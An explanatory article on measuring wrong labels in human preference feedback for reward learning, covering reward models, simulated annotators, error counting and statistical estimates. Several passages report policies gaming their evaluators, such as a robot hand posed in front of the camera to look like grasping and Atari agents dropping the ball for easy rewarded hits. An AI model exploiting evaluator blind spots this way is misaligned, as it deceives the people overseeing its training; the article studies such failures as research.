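# Measuring label noise in preference feedback over the course of reward learning

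## Preference comparisons, reward models and wrong labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on tasks that are hard to score with a formula. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour at a time and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to predict a score, and the system then trains to raise that score. Each judgement is a training label, and some labels are wrong, meaning the person preferred the behaviour that did worse at the task. Researchers call these mistakes label noise. The share of wrong labels matters because the system gets nearly all its information about the goal from these judgements, and that share may change during training.

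### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the loop in the form that most later work has kept. Others had trained agents from human ratings and rankings before, mostly on much simpler problems. This team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. Their set-up has two parts that learn. The policy chooses the actions, and the reward model gives each moment of behaviour a number that stands in for the reward. Three processes run side by side:

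1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it so that it collects more of the predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips from the recorded behaviour, and an annotator says which clip of each pair is better.
3. Another program refits the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far, and the new predictions go back to the policy.

The annotators were mostly contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. With about 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as they do when reinforcement learning uses the real reward. The Atari runs used 5,500 comparisons and still fell short on several games. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned to backflip from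 about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

Christiano and colleagues also ran the loop with a program in place of the contractors. The program always chose the clip with the higher score in the task itself, such as the points in a game. This score is the true reward, and a program that uses it to label clips is a synthetic annotator. The policy never receives the true reward, but the experimenters can look it up for any pair of clips and check a label against it.

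The loop is the same for language models, except that the annotator compares two written answers to the same prompt. The annotator may also be another AI model.

### From comparisons to a reward

An annotator supplies only a choice, while the policy needs a number to maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It converts the scores of two options into the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

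P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A or, for a language model, one score for the whole answer. Equal scores give a probability of one half, which rises towards one as A's advantage grows. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*. Chess ratings work the same way, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

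To fit the reward model, the training program minimises the cross-entropy loss, a penalty for having given a low probability to what the annotator chose:

loss = −[y(A) · ln P(A over B) + y(B) · ln P(B over A)]

If the annotator picks A, then y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0.

Suppose a reward model gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which sum to 2.0, and the three steps of clip B rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which sum to 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and a training step widens the difference a little. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the step narrows the difference. The loss is steeper in the second case, with a slope of 0.73 rather than 0.27, so one label that contradicts the reward model offsets nearly three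 that agree with it.

A label that contradicts the reward model pushes its scores harder than one that agrees, which is useful when the model is wrong and harmful when the annotator is. The imbalance grows fast with the difference in scores. At a difference of 5, a contradicting label pushes about 150 times as hard as an agreeing one. Christiano and colleagues reduced this imbalance by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors however obvious the right answer is. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this means a 5% chance of a wrong label on even the easiest pair.

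### What counts as a wrong label

The reward gap Δ is the difference in true reward between the two options. A label is wrong if the option it marks as preferred has the lower true reward. The error rate ε is the share of wrong labels among decided comparisons, those in which the annotator picked one of the options.

The 2017 contractors had keys for left, right, "tie" and "can't tell". They used "tie" for clips that looked about the same and "can't tell" for clips they could not follow, such as one in which the pendulum had swung off the screen. A tie entered the data as an even split, with y(A) and y(B) both at one half, so it still trains the reward model by drawing the two scores together. A "can't tell" answer never entered the data. Neither answer ranks the worse option higher, so neither is an error, although a tie on a pair with a large gap loses information.

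The measured error rate can depend heavily on which pairs are included in the denominator. Suppose an annotator sees 100 pairs, calls 10 of them ties, cannot judge another 10, and gets 12 of the remaining 80 wrong. The error rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. If the annotator has no option to call a tie or decline to judge, and guesses on those 20 pairs instead, about 10 of the guesses will be wrong. The error rate then rises to about 22%, even though the annotator and the clips are the same. Projects differ in whether they allow ties. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a five-point answer scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, asked their five volunteers to avoid ties so that every query would yield a decision.

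A few decided comparisons are neither right nor wrong because the gap between the two clips is exactly zero. In Atari games where points are rare, two short clips often both score zero. Anyone who reports an error rate has to say whether such pairs are included.

The definition also inherits any fault in the true reward. Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's total true reward above the animation, and in some comparisons most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. These labels count as errors, but it is far from clear that the volunteers were wrong about which behaviour was better. A similar mismatch seems to have helped Christiano and colleagues train a four-legged robot, the Ant. They had told the contractors to put standing upright first, and the human labels trained the robot better than the synthetic ones did.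 So ε measures departure from a stated standard, and a high value can result from a fault in that standard.

### Flips, near-ties and systematic errors

Wrong labels come about in different ways, and the differences decide what further labelling can repair.

A random flip is equally likely for every pair, regardless of the reward gap. For example, an annotator might press the right arrow when they meant to press the left. This mistake is as likely when one robot is running and the other has fallen over as when both are running.

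Annotators make mistakes on near-ties because the gap is too small for them to perceive reliably. If two robots run to the right and one is a few per cent faster, an annotator may pick the slower one. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the true reward, already includes such mistakes, since it gives the worse option a probability of 1 / (1 + e^Δ) of being chosen, where Δ is the gap in reward. That probability is 5% at a gap of 3, 27% at a gap of 1 and 48% at a gap of 0.1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the formula differed from the label a noiseless annotator would have given.

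Systematic errors are tied to some feature of the options being compared. In the classic case, described in OpenAI's post, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators approved because the robot appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene to make depth visible. For written answers, Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery of the user and undue weight on the opening words as sources of such errors.

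Collecting many labels for the same comparison separates systematic errors from other errors. If many annotators compare the same pair of running robots, most will choose the faster one, because a flip or a close call favours the worse option less than half the time. But most annotators will be wrong about the robot hand if they all see it filmed from the same angle, and collecting more such labels makes the reward model more confident in the mistake.

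Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe both random and feature-dependent errors with one function, N(A, B), the probability that an annotator reverses the correct label on a given pair. Errors are random flips if N is constant, but cluster if N depends on features of the pair. In one version, N rises as the two clips grow more alike. In another, it depends on how much the clips differ in the force applied at the robot's joints, since violent movement looks unstable and is hard to judge. They also had AI models label pairs of images, and found most of the wrong labels on pairs that looked similar. Images that look alike can still differ in true reward, however. In a robot football task, the ball was sometimes almost hidden behind the goal, so two images could look the same even though one was much closer to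 success.

### The simulated annotators of B-Pref

To study these errors under control, researchers need annotators whose faults they can set. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, supplied a set that others still use. B-Pref is a benchmark of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks in which a program reads the true reward and then departs from it by a known rule. The basic annotator, the Oracle, always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the others changes one thing:

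| Annotator | Rule | Setting | Resulting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoc | Draws its choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, with Δ multiplied by a constant β | β = 1 | Errors, most often on near-ties |
| Myopic | Weights each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip | γ = 0.9 | Systematic errors |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then reverses the label with a fixed probability | 10% | Random flips |
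| Skip | Discards the pair if even the better clip earns too little | 10% of the policy's average for a clip | Fewer labels, no errors |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the gap is too small | 10% of the policy's average for a clip | Ties, no errors |

The constant β sets how strongly the annotator's choice depends on the difference between the options. When β is zero, the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, it becomes the Oracle. The Myopic rule gives most of the weight to the end of a clip. In the walking tasks a clip has 50 steps, and with γ = 0.9 the last ten carry about two thirds of the total weight. A robot that walks well for most of the clip and stumbles at the end can therefore lose to one that stumbles for most of the clip and walks well at the end, and the result will be the same every time the two are compared.

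Stoc and Mistake combine into one curve. If p is the probability of a flip (B-Pref writes it as ε, which here stands for the overall error rate), the chance of a wrong label on a pair with gap Δ is

p + (1 − 2p) / (1 + e^(βΔ))

With β = 1 and p = 0.1, this gives an error rate of 50% at a gap of zero, 32% at 1, 14% at 3 and almost 10% from about 6 onward. As the gap widens, near-tie errors become rare and nearly all the remaining errors are flips. Cao and colleagues, who used both annotators, describe the flips as labels that "no reward function can explain". A Bradley-Terry reward model does account for errors on close pairs, and can learn from their frequency how close the pair was.

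Lee and colleagues varied one fault at a time and did not claim that any single fault resembles a person. Later work often combines the faults. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), a study of training for many users with different tastes, applies all five rules in turn to every comparison, with β = 12 and a 10% chance of flipping the label. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same faults to annotators who give a yes or no on a single clip.

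### Why the timing of errors matters

The loop must collect feedback while the policy is changing. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. Fresh comparisons from the current policy prevent this, but they also give the annotator different pairs in each feedback round.

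An annotator with a fixed rule can therefore show a changing error rate. If the typical reward gap falls from 3 to 0.3 as the policy becomes more consistent, Stoc's error rate on such pairs rises from 5% to 43%, even though β stays at 1. The Equal annotator's threshold does change, because B-Pref raises it as the policy's performance improves. For example, suppose a walking robot has episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50. When the policy earns 200 per episode, an average clip earns 10, and the annotator calls a tie if the gap is below 1. When the policy earns 900, the threshold is 4.5. A gap of 3 therefore produces a decision early in training and a tie later on.

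Small gaps also occur in early rounds, because an untrained policy moves at random and, as Lee and colleagues note, its clips give an annotator little basis for preferring one over another. The way the program selects pairs also matters. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent annotators the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Lee and colleagues found, on a four-legged robot, that selecting uncertain pairs brought more ties from the Equal annotator than other selection methods.

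How long a wrong label stays in the training data also depends on when it was given. On the 2017 robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy, and labelling slowed as training went on. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500, the first 2,500 had been dropped, along with any errors in them, while errors from the last round remained.

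Language model developers collect comparisons in coarser steps. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, ideally comparing answers from a recent version of the model. The buyer discards more of the early batches because the instructions are still changing. The annotators may well be improving while the answers become harder to tell apart, and a weekly error rate combines both effects.

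## Measuring the error rate when the true reward is known

When experimenters can look up the true reward, they can count the wrong labels with a few lines of arithmetic. It is harder to decide which comparisons to count, how many to collect, and whether the recorded reward is a fair standard for the annotators' judgement.

### The counting procedure

1. Hide the true reward from the annotator and the policy. An annotator who sees the score can simply copy it, and a policy that sees it can learn from it directly, so its clips would no longer come from a system trained on feedback. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, blacked out the score on the screen and withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended.
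2. Record the true reward of both options, summed over exactly the steps that the annotator saw. Store the feedback round, the version of the policy behind each clip and the rule that selected the pair.
3. Mark each label right or wrong by the sign of the reward gap.
4. Set aside the pairs that the annotator skipped or called a tie, and those with a gap of exactly zero. Report the number of each.
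5. Divide the wrong labels by all the labels that remain. Do this for each feedback round and, within the round, for bands of reward gap.

For example, an annotator sees 220 pairs in one round, skips 10, calls 25 ties, and picks a winner in 5 pairs whose true rewards are equal. That leaves 180 decided comparisons. If 18 of them favour the worse option, the error rate is 10%. The bands might look like this:

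| Reward gap | Decided | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 1 to 3 | 60 | 4 | 7% | 3% to 16% |
| Above 3 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 1% to 9% |
| All | 180 | 18 | 10% | 6% to 15% |

Two thirds of these errors are on close pairs. The boundaries should stay the same throughout the run, because a later analysis uses them to split a change in the error rate by reward gap.

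Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, keep the same books under different names. They count the pairs on which label and reward agree (P), the pairs on which they disagree (Q), the pairs tied only in the reward (X₀) and the pairs tied only in the label (Y₀). The error rate is Q / (P + Q). Their coefficient combines all four counts:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

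The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties it equals 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 at an error rate of 10%. In the example above, if the true rewards differed in all 25 pairs that the annotator called ties, it is 0.74, because ties count as missing agreement. Muslimani and colleagues instead treat an expert's labels as correct and use the coefficient to grade a hand-written reward function against them. The counts are the same either way, so they can't be used to tell whether the labels or the reward function is at fault.

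How ties are counted can change the measured error rate by several percentage points. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,000 human labels on drone stunts with a hand-written reward. The labels agreed with the reward on 561 pairs and contradicted it on 363, and the other 76 were ties. The disagreement rate is 39% if ties are left out, 36% if they are included in the total but not counted as disagreements, and 44% if they are counted as disagreements.

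Some studies also call a pair with a small gap a tie, as B-Pref's Equal annotator does. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does so for 25-step robot-arm clips whose rewards differ by less than 12.5, out of a maximum of 250 per clip. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 5% of the average clip's reward. The rule suits simulated annotators, but in a measurement of human error it removes the pairs on which people err most. Dropping the lowest band from the table would cut the error rate from 10% to about 4%, even though the annotator is the same.

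Games differ greatly in how many close pairs they produce. In the racing game Enduro, points accrue continuously with the car's speed, so one of two nearly identical clips can have a true reward just a single point higher. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs have a gap of exactly zero. Overall error rates from Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge are therefore hard to compare unless the bands and the zero-gap pairs are reported too.

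### New comparisons and the accumulated store

Training programs usually keep old labels and add new ones. Ibarz and colleagues put every comparison into one growing store and trained the reward model on random samples from it. The error rate of such a store responds slowly to changes late in training. If nine rounds of 200 decided comparisons each have 10% errors and a tenth round of the same size has 20%, the error rate for new comparisons doubles, but the rate for the whole store rises only from 10% to 11%.

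A labelling schedule that slows down makes this worse. In the Atari study, 500 comparisons came before the main training began and up to 6,300 more followed, at a rate roughly proportional to 5 / (5 + T), where T is the number of steps taken so far in millions. By the end of the run, at 50 million steps, the rate had fallen to one eleventh of its initial value. Contractors labelled about every six hours, or about every 1.2 million steps. The formula implies that the first batch after the initial 500 held about 560 comparisons and the last about 60. If every label in that last batch had been wrong, the error rate of the full store would have risen by less than one percentage point.

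The store's error rate is still worth reporting, because the reward model learns from the store. But only the new comparisons show how well people are judging the current policy.

Some entries in the store do not belong in either count of human errors because no annotator judged them. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues added 1,000 automatic labels to the initial 500 by pairing each early clip with one from an expert player and marking the expert's clip as better. Some of these labels may well have been wrong, since the expert played Enduro rather badly.

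The rule for selecting pairs can also make rounds differ. Merk and colleagues chose a third of their pairs at random and a third because several reward models disagreed about them. Each pair in the remaining third matched a clip made after the latest reward update with one made before it. If the policy is improving, these pairs will tend to have wider gaps than pairs of new clips, and annotators will find them easier to judge. The random third gives the cleanest series over time. The Atari study selected all its clips at random, after finding that selection by disagreement brought no improvement.

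### How many comparisons are enough

An error rate of 10% from 180 comparisons is an estimate, and another 180 pairs from the same policy would have given a somewhat different figure. Wilson's formula gives an interval that behaves well at low rates:

(ε + z²/2n ± z·√(ε(1 − ε)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of decided comparisons and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With ε = 0.10 and n = 180, the interval runs from 6.4% to 15.3%. If the measured error rate is 14% in the next round, the annotators may not have changed.

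Detecting a change between two rounds takes more data than most people expect. The number of decided comparisons needed in each round is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂)] / (ε₂ − ε₁)²

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change when there is none to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the power). For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 in each round. A rise from 10% to 20% needs only about 200. With 180 comparisons in each round, an experimenter would miss a rise from 10% to 15% about seven times in ten.

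Labelling 680 comparisons takes only about 55 minutes at Ibarz and colleagues' rate of 750 an hour, but the training loop collects few comparisons late in the run. On the Atari schedule, an experimenter would have to pool the last quarter of training to get 680, and would need more than that to allow for ties. Pooling would also hide any change in the error rate within that quarter. It would be better to collect extra comparisons for measurement at a few fixed points in training and keep them out of the reward model's data.

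Both formulas assume that errors in different comparisons are independent. That fails if the same clip appears in many pairs, since an annotator who misreads the clip may get several of them wrong. In one of their set-ups, Yang and colleagues built 2,000 pairs out of 400 clips, so each clip appeared in ten pairs on average. A program supplied those labels, but with human annotators the interval would be too narrow. Merk and colleagues avoided the problem by using each clip at most once. Even if the error rate never changes, about one round in 20 will fall outside its 95% interval by chance, so a steady trend is better evidence of a change than a single bad round.

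### Human error rates in the Atari study

Ibarz and colleagues applied the loop to nine Atari games, after first training the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player. Most of their runs used a synthetic annotator. The others used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clips, which each lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. As in 2017, the contractors could call a tie or decline to judge. They supplied up to 6,800 labels per run, about nine hours of work at the pace given above.

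The human mistake rates in these runs were between 5% and 10%. The paper gives only this range, not a curve over training, so the error rate could have stayed constant, risen or fallen. An average over the whole run also gives the early part more weight, because on the full schedule half of the labels had come in by about 10 million steps, a fifth of the way through. If 5% of labels had been wrong up to that point and 15% after it, the error rate would have tripled, but the average would be 10%, at the top of the reported range.

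Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of the contractors' disadvantage against the synthetic annotator to such mistakes, and tested this by injecting errors into synthetic labels. Human labels gave clearly worse results than synthetic labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, about the same results in most other games, and better results in Beamrider. Random mistakes cannot explain the Beamrider result, and they explain only part of the differences elsewhere.

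### When the annotator and the score want different things

The contractors also sometimes judged clips by goals other than the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball above scoring points, so the reward model could favour dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. Measuring errors against the game score counts all these labels as errors, along with mistakes caused by fatigue.

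Defining the "true reward" involved some choices. In every game except Pong, Ibarz and colleagues had the synthetic annotator apply a penalty that is not in the Atari score when a game ended. If one clip earns 100 points and then ends the game, and another earns nothing but survives, a person who prefers the second is wrong by the score but may be right once the penalty is included. The experimenter therefore has to fix the standard before looking at the labels and report it with the error rate.

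A practical check is to recount errors in the same labels against a second standard, such as the true reward plus a penalty for deaths. If the penalty cuts the error rate from 25% to 8%, most of the apparent mistakes came from a difference in aims. Sorting pairs by event provides similar evidence, because slips should be spread over all pairs, whereas a dislike of deaths will affect only pairs in which exactly one clip contains a death. With enough candidate standards, one will fit almost any set of labels, so it is safer to choose the second standard from the annotators' instructions or their explanations of their choices, and to test it on pairs not used to choose it.

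Even where the aims match, the sum of rewards within a clip can be the wrong thing to compare. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. In one clip, the car is about to crash but has not yet lost any reward. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher sum, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

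Knox and colleagues propose judging clips by regret, the amount by which the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the reward earned in the clip and V is the total reward that an ideal policy would go on to collect from a given situation. Say a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 50. The first car starts out safe (V = 0), earns 0 and ends facing an unavoidable crash (V = −50), so its regret is 50. The second starts where the best available outcome is a scrape (V = −1), earns −1 and ends safe (V = 0), so its regret is 0. By summed reward, a preference for the second car is a wrong label. By regret it is right, and by a wide margin.

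In a grid-world task with human annotators, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, but it is too early to make regret the default standard for counting errors. V is easy to compute in a small grid world, but in Atari an experimenter could only approximate it, and errors in V would be counted as label errors. Using regret also assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. The Atari contractors were told to judge only the visible outcome, which pushed them towards summed reward, so the game score is a fairer standard for them than for annotators without that instruction.

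### Error rates above 50%

Guessing on every pair gives an error rate of 50%, and random flips and near-ties give less, so none of these can explain a rate that is reliably above 50%. At that rate, the labels must contain information about the reward, because reversing every label would make them agree with it more often than not. This can happen when the labelers' aims differ from the true reward, or when something such as a misleading camera angle causes systematic errors.

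Yang and colleagues found rates in this range when they checked human labels for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases for clips from human demonstrations and 55% for clips from a policy trained to copy demonstrations. They describe the labels as exceptionally noisy and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance in this task.

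The labels called "noisy" appear to have come from experts, not the careless annotators the word suggests. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) traces them to the team behind *Preference Transformer* (2023). That team labelled its own comparisons because it thought robot tasks needed expert judgement, and it expected "high-quality and clean labels". *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) also describes the annotators as domain experts who worked from specific criteria.

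Those criteria may be the source of the problem. *Preference Transformer* instructed annotators to mark down a hopping robot for an unsteady landing even if it had travelled further. The task reward was higher for speed and for staying upright, with a small penalty for effort, so a fast but clumsy hop could have the higher reward even when the annotator preferred the other clip. The paper reports high disagreement between people and the reward on all the tasks it compared, and attributes this to flaws in the reward. In a maze task, for instance, people considered the robot's heading, which was not part of the reward. A similar mismatch on the pen task is plausible, though nobody has shown which feature of the clips the annotators were following.

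Each set also has only 100 pairs, which gives 95% intervals of about 50% to 69% for the first and 45% to 64% for the second. If the annotators used the neutral option that *Preference Transformer* allowed, there were fewer decided pairs and the intervals are even wider. The 55% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and the 60% is barely distinguishable from it, so the evidence that the labels point the wrong way is suggestive at best. The data do rule out an error rate as low as the Atari contractors' 5% to 10%, and experts who were trying to apply the reward would be unlikely to do so badly.

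A high score from a policy trained on these labels is little evidence that the labels are accurate, unless the score is shown to depend on the reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the method in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reached 76 and 75 on the two sets, while two standard methods that had the true reward scored between 42 and 54. But those policies learned from fixed recordings, and on some collections of recordings a policy does well whatever reward it receives, because staying close to the recorded behaviour is enough. Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on other data for this reason. A useful check, which *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* applies to its own datasets, is to train with rewards that are all zero, random or reversed and see whether the score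 drops.

Merk and colleagues' drone labels show that the error rate can stay below 50% even when the hand-written reward doesn't match what people value. Annotators disagreed with the reward on 39% of decided pairs (95% interval about 36% to 42%). Guessing alone would explain this only if they had guessed on nearly four fifths of those pairs, even though they could call a tie. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward misses much of what people value in a stunt, which seems more likely.

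Researchers should rule out a clerical mistake before interpreting a high error rate. Merk and colleagues write 0 when the first clip is better, while Muslimani and colleagues write 1. A program that confuses the two conventions turns an error rate of 10% into 90%. The quickest test is to check the pairs with the largest reward gaps, since an attentive annotator whose aims match the true reward should label nearly all of them correctly. If most of those labels are wrong and there is no clerical mistake, researchers should replay the clips with the annotators and ask why they chose as they did.

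## Estimating the error rate when the true reward is unknown

Nobody can look up the true reward of an essay or a travel recommendation. To estimate how many labels on such answers are wrong, researchers have to compare the labels with a substitute for the true reward, and every substitute is sometimes wrong too.

| Substitute | Procedure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expert re-labelling | Experts judge a random sample of the comparisons again, with more time | Experts err less than the annotators, and on different pairs |
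| Checkable tasks | Annotators compare answers to questions with known solutions | They err as often here as on open-ended questions |
| Hidden test items | Researchers mix in pairs whose better option they already know | The test items are as hard as the other pairs |
| Committee of reward models | Several strong reward models score both options | The models do not share mistakes with each other or with the annotators |
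| Repeated labelling | Several annotators judge the same comparison | The annotators err independently |

Hidden test items and checkable tasks allow a direct count of wrong labels, but only on the test pairs. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. Nearly all the workers were therefore paying attention, but an error rate under 3% on such easy items does not predict the rate on harder ones. In the same study, workers underestimated how often answers contained factual errors.

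Checkable tasks have a similar limit, since an error rate measured on maths may not carry over to advice or fiction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair in both orders. GPT-4, which was much worse at maths than today's models, accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 judgements, even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked directly. When given its own solution as a reference, it failed in only 3 of 20.

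### The estimate from repeated labels

Repeated labelling needs no outside standard. Suppose two annotators judge the same comparison, neither can call a tie, and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that only the first is wrong is ε(1 − ε), and the chance that only the second is wrong is the same, so the disagreement rate D is

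D = 2ε(1 − ε)

Solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

If the annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, D is 0.27 and ε is (1 − √0.46) / 2, or about 16%. The error rate is lower than the disagreement rate because each disagreement has one wrong label and one right one. The equation has a second solution, 84%, because two annotators who are each wrong 84% of the time would agree as often as two who are each wrong 16% of the time. Choosing 16% assumes that annotators do better than chance.

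Agreement near 73% is common for language model data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the labelers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The formula gives error rates of 16% for the first group and 13% for the second. The unscreened group may have been more accurate, or its members may have made the same mistakes more often.

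The formula underestimates the error rate when some pairs are harder than others. If half the pairs are obvious and annotators guess at random on the rest, the error rate is 25%. Two annotators also disagree 25% of the time, so the formula gives 15%. The disagreement rate does, however, set an upper limit. If a fraction e of annotators err on a pair, two of them disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is at least e when e is no more than one half. With 73% agreement, the average error rate is therefore between 16% and 27%, provided that no more than half of annotators err on any pair.

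*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which paid labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts, provides a rough check on where the true error rate lies in such a range. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On comparisons with three labels, taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. It should have risen to about 78% if errors were independent and all pairs equally hard, and stayed at 72% if every disagreement came from pairs on which labelers chose at random. The observed 77% is close to the first prediction, so the formula's 17% is probably not far too low for these labels, unless the labelers and the researchers made the same mistakes.

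The calculation also changes when annotators have more than two options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the best of four texts and agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed. With four options, two people can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula for two options does not apply.

Annotators may also differ in accuracy. If there are at least three, how often each pair agrees can show who errs most. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) gives fast methods for this, which also assume that errors are independent.

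### Shared mistakes

Two annotators who always prefer the longer answer agree on every comparison. The formula then gives an error rate of zero, even if the shorter answer is better 40% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance of a joint mistake as a function of the two error rates and ρ, the correlation between the errors. For two annotators with the same error rate, this chance is ε² + ρε(1 − ε). The disagreement rate becomes

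D = 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ)

The same 73% agreement then fits very different error rates:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Implied error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 34% |
| 0.46 | 50% |

Annotators who agree 73% of the time could be doing no better than chance if the correlation between their errors is 0.46. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that this correlation is a separate unknown from the error rates, so agreement rates cannot show which row applies. The correlation has to be measured on comparisons with known answers. When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge false claims, the correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.25. At that value, 73% agreement implies an error rate of 24%.

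For the same reason, a rise in agreement during training is weak evidence that the labels have improved, since agreement can rise without the labels matching the true reward more closely.

Contradictions reveal some errors even when the correct answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues present a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two models that both accept both claims share an error. The equivalent test for preference labels is to show each pair again with the options reversed. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, and GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts on 35% of them. If one answer in each pair was truly better and GPT-4 always picked a winner, at least 17.5% of its labels were wrong. But some of the pairs were probably real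 ties, and the test doesn't detect errors where the judge picks the worse answer in both orders.

### Correcting for an imperfect standard

When experts re-label a sample, some of their disagreements with the annotators are the experts' own mistakes. Let δ be the experts' error rate and d the share of comparisons on which expert and annotator disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

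d = ε(1 − δ) + δ(1 − ε) = δ + ε(1 − 2δ)

Rearranging gives

ε = (d − δ) / (1 − 2δ)

With d = 25% and δ = 10%, the annotators' error rate is 0.15 / 0.80, or about 19%. If δ is 20% instead, the error rate is about 8%. If δ is larger than d, the formula gives a negative number, a sign that the estimate of δ is too high or that the experts and annotators share mistakes.

Rogan and Gladen published a more general version in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. It allows two different error rates for the standard. Suppose the standard marks a right label as wrong with probability a, and passes a wrong label as right with probability b. Then

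ε = (d − a) / (1 − a − b)

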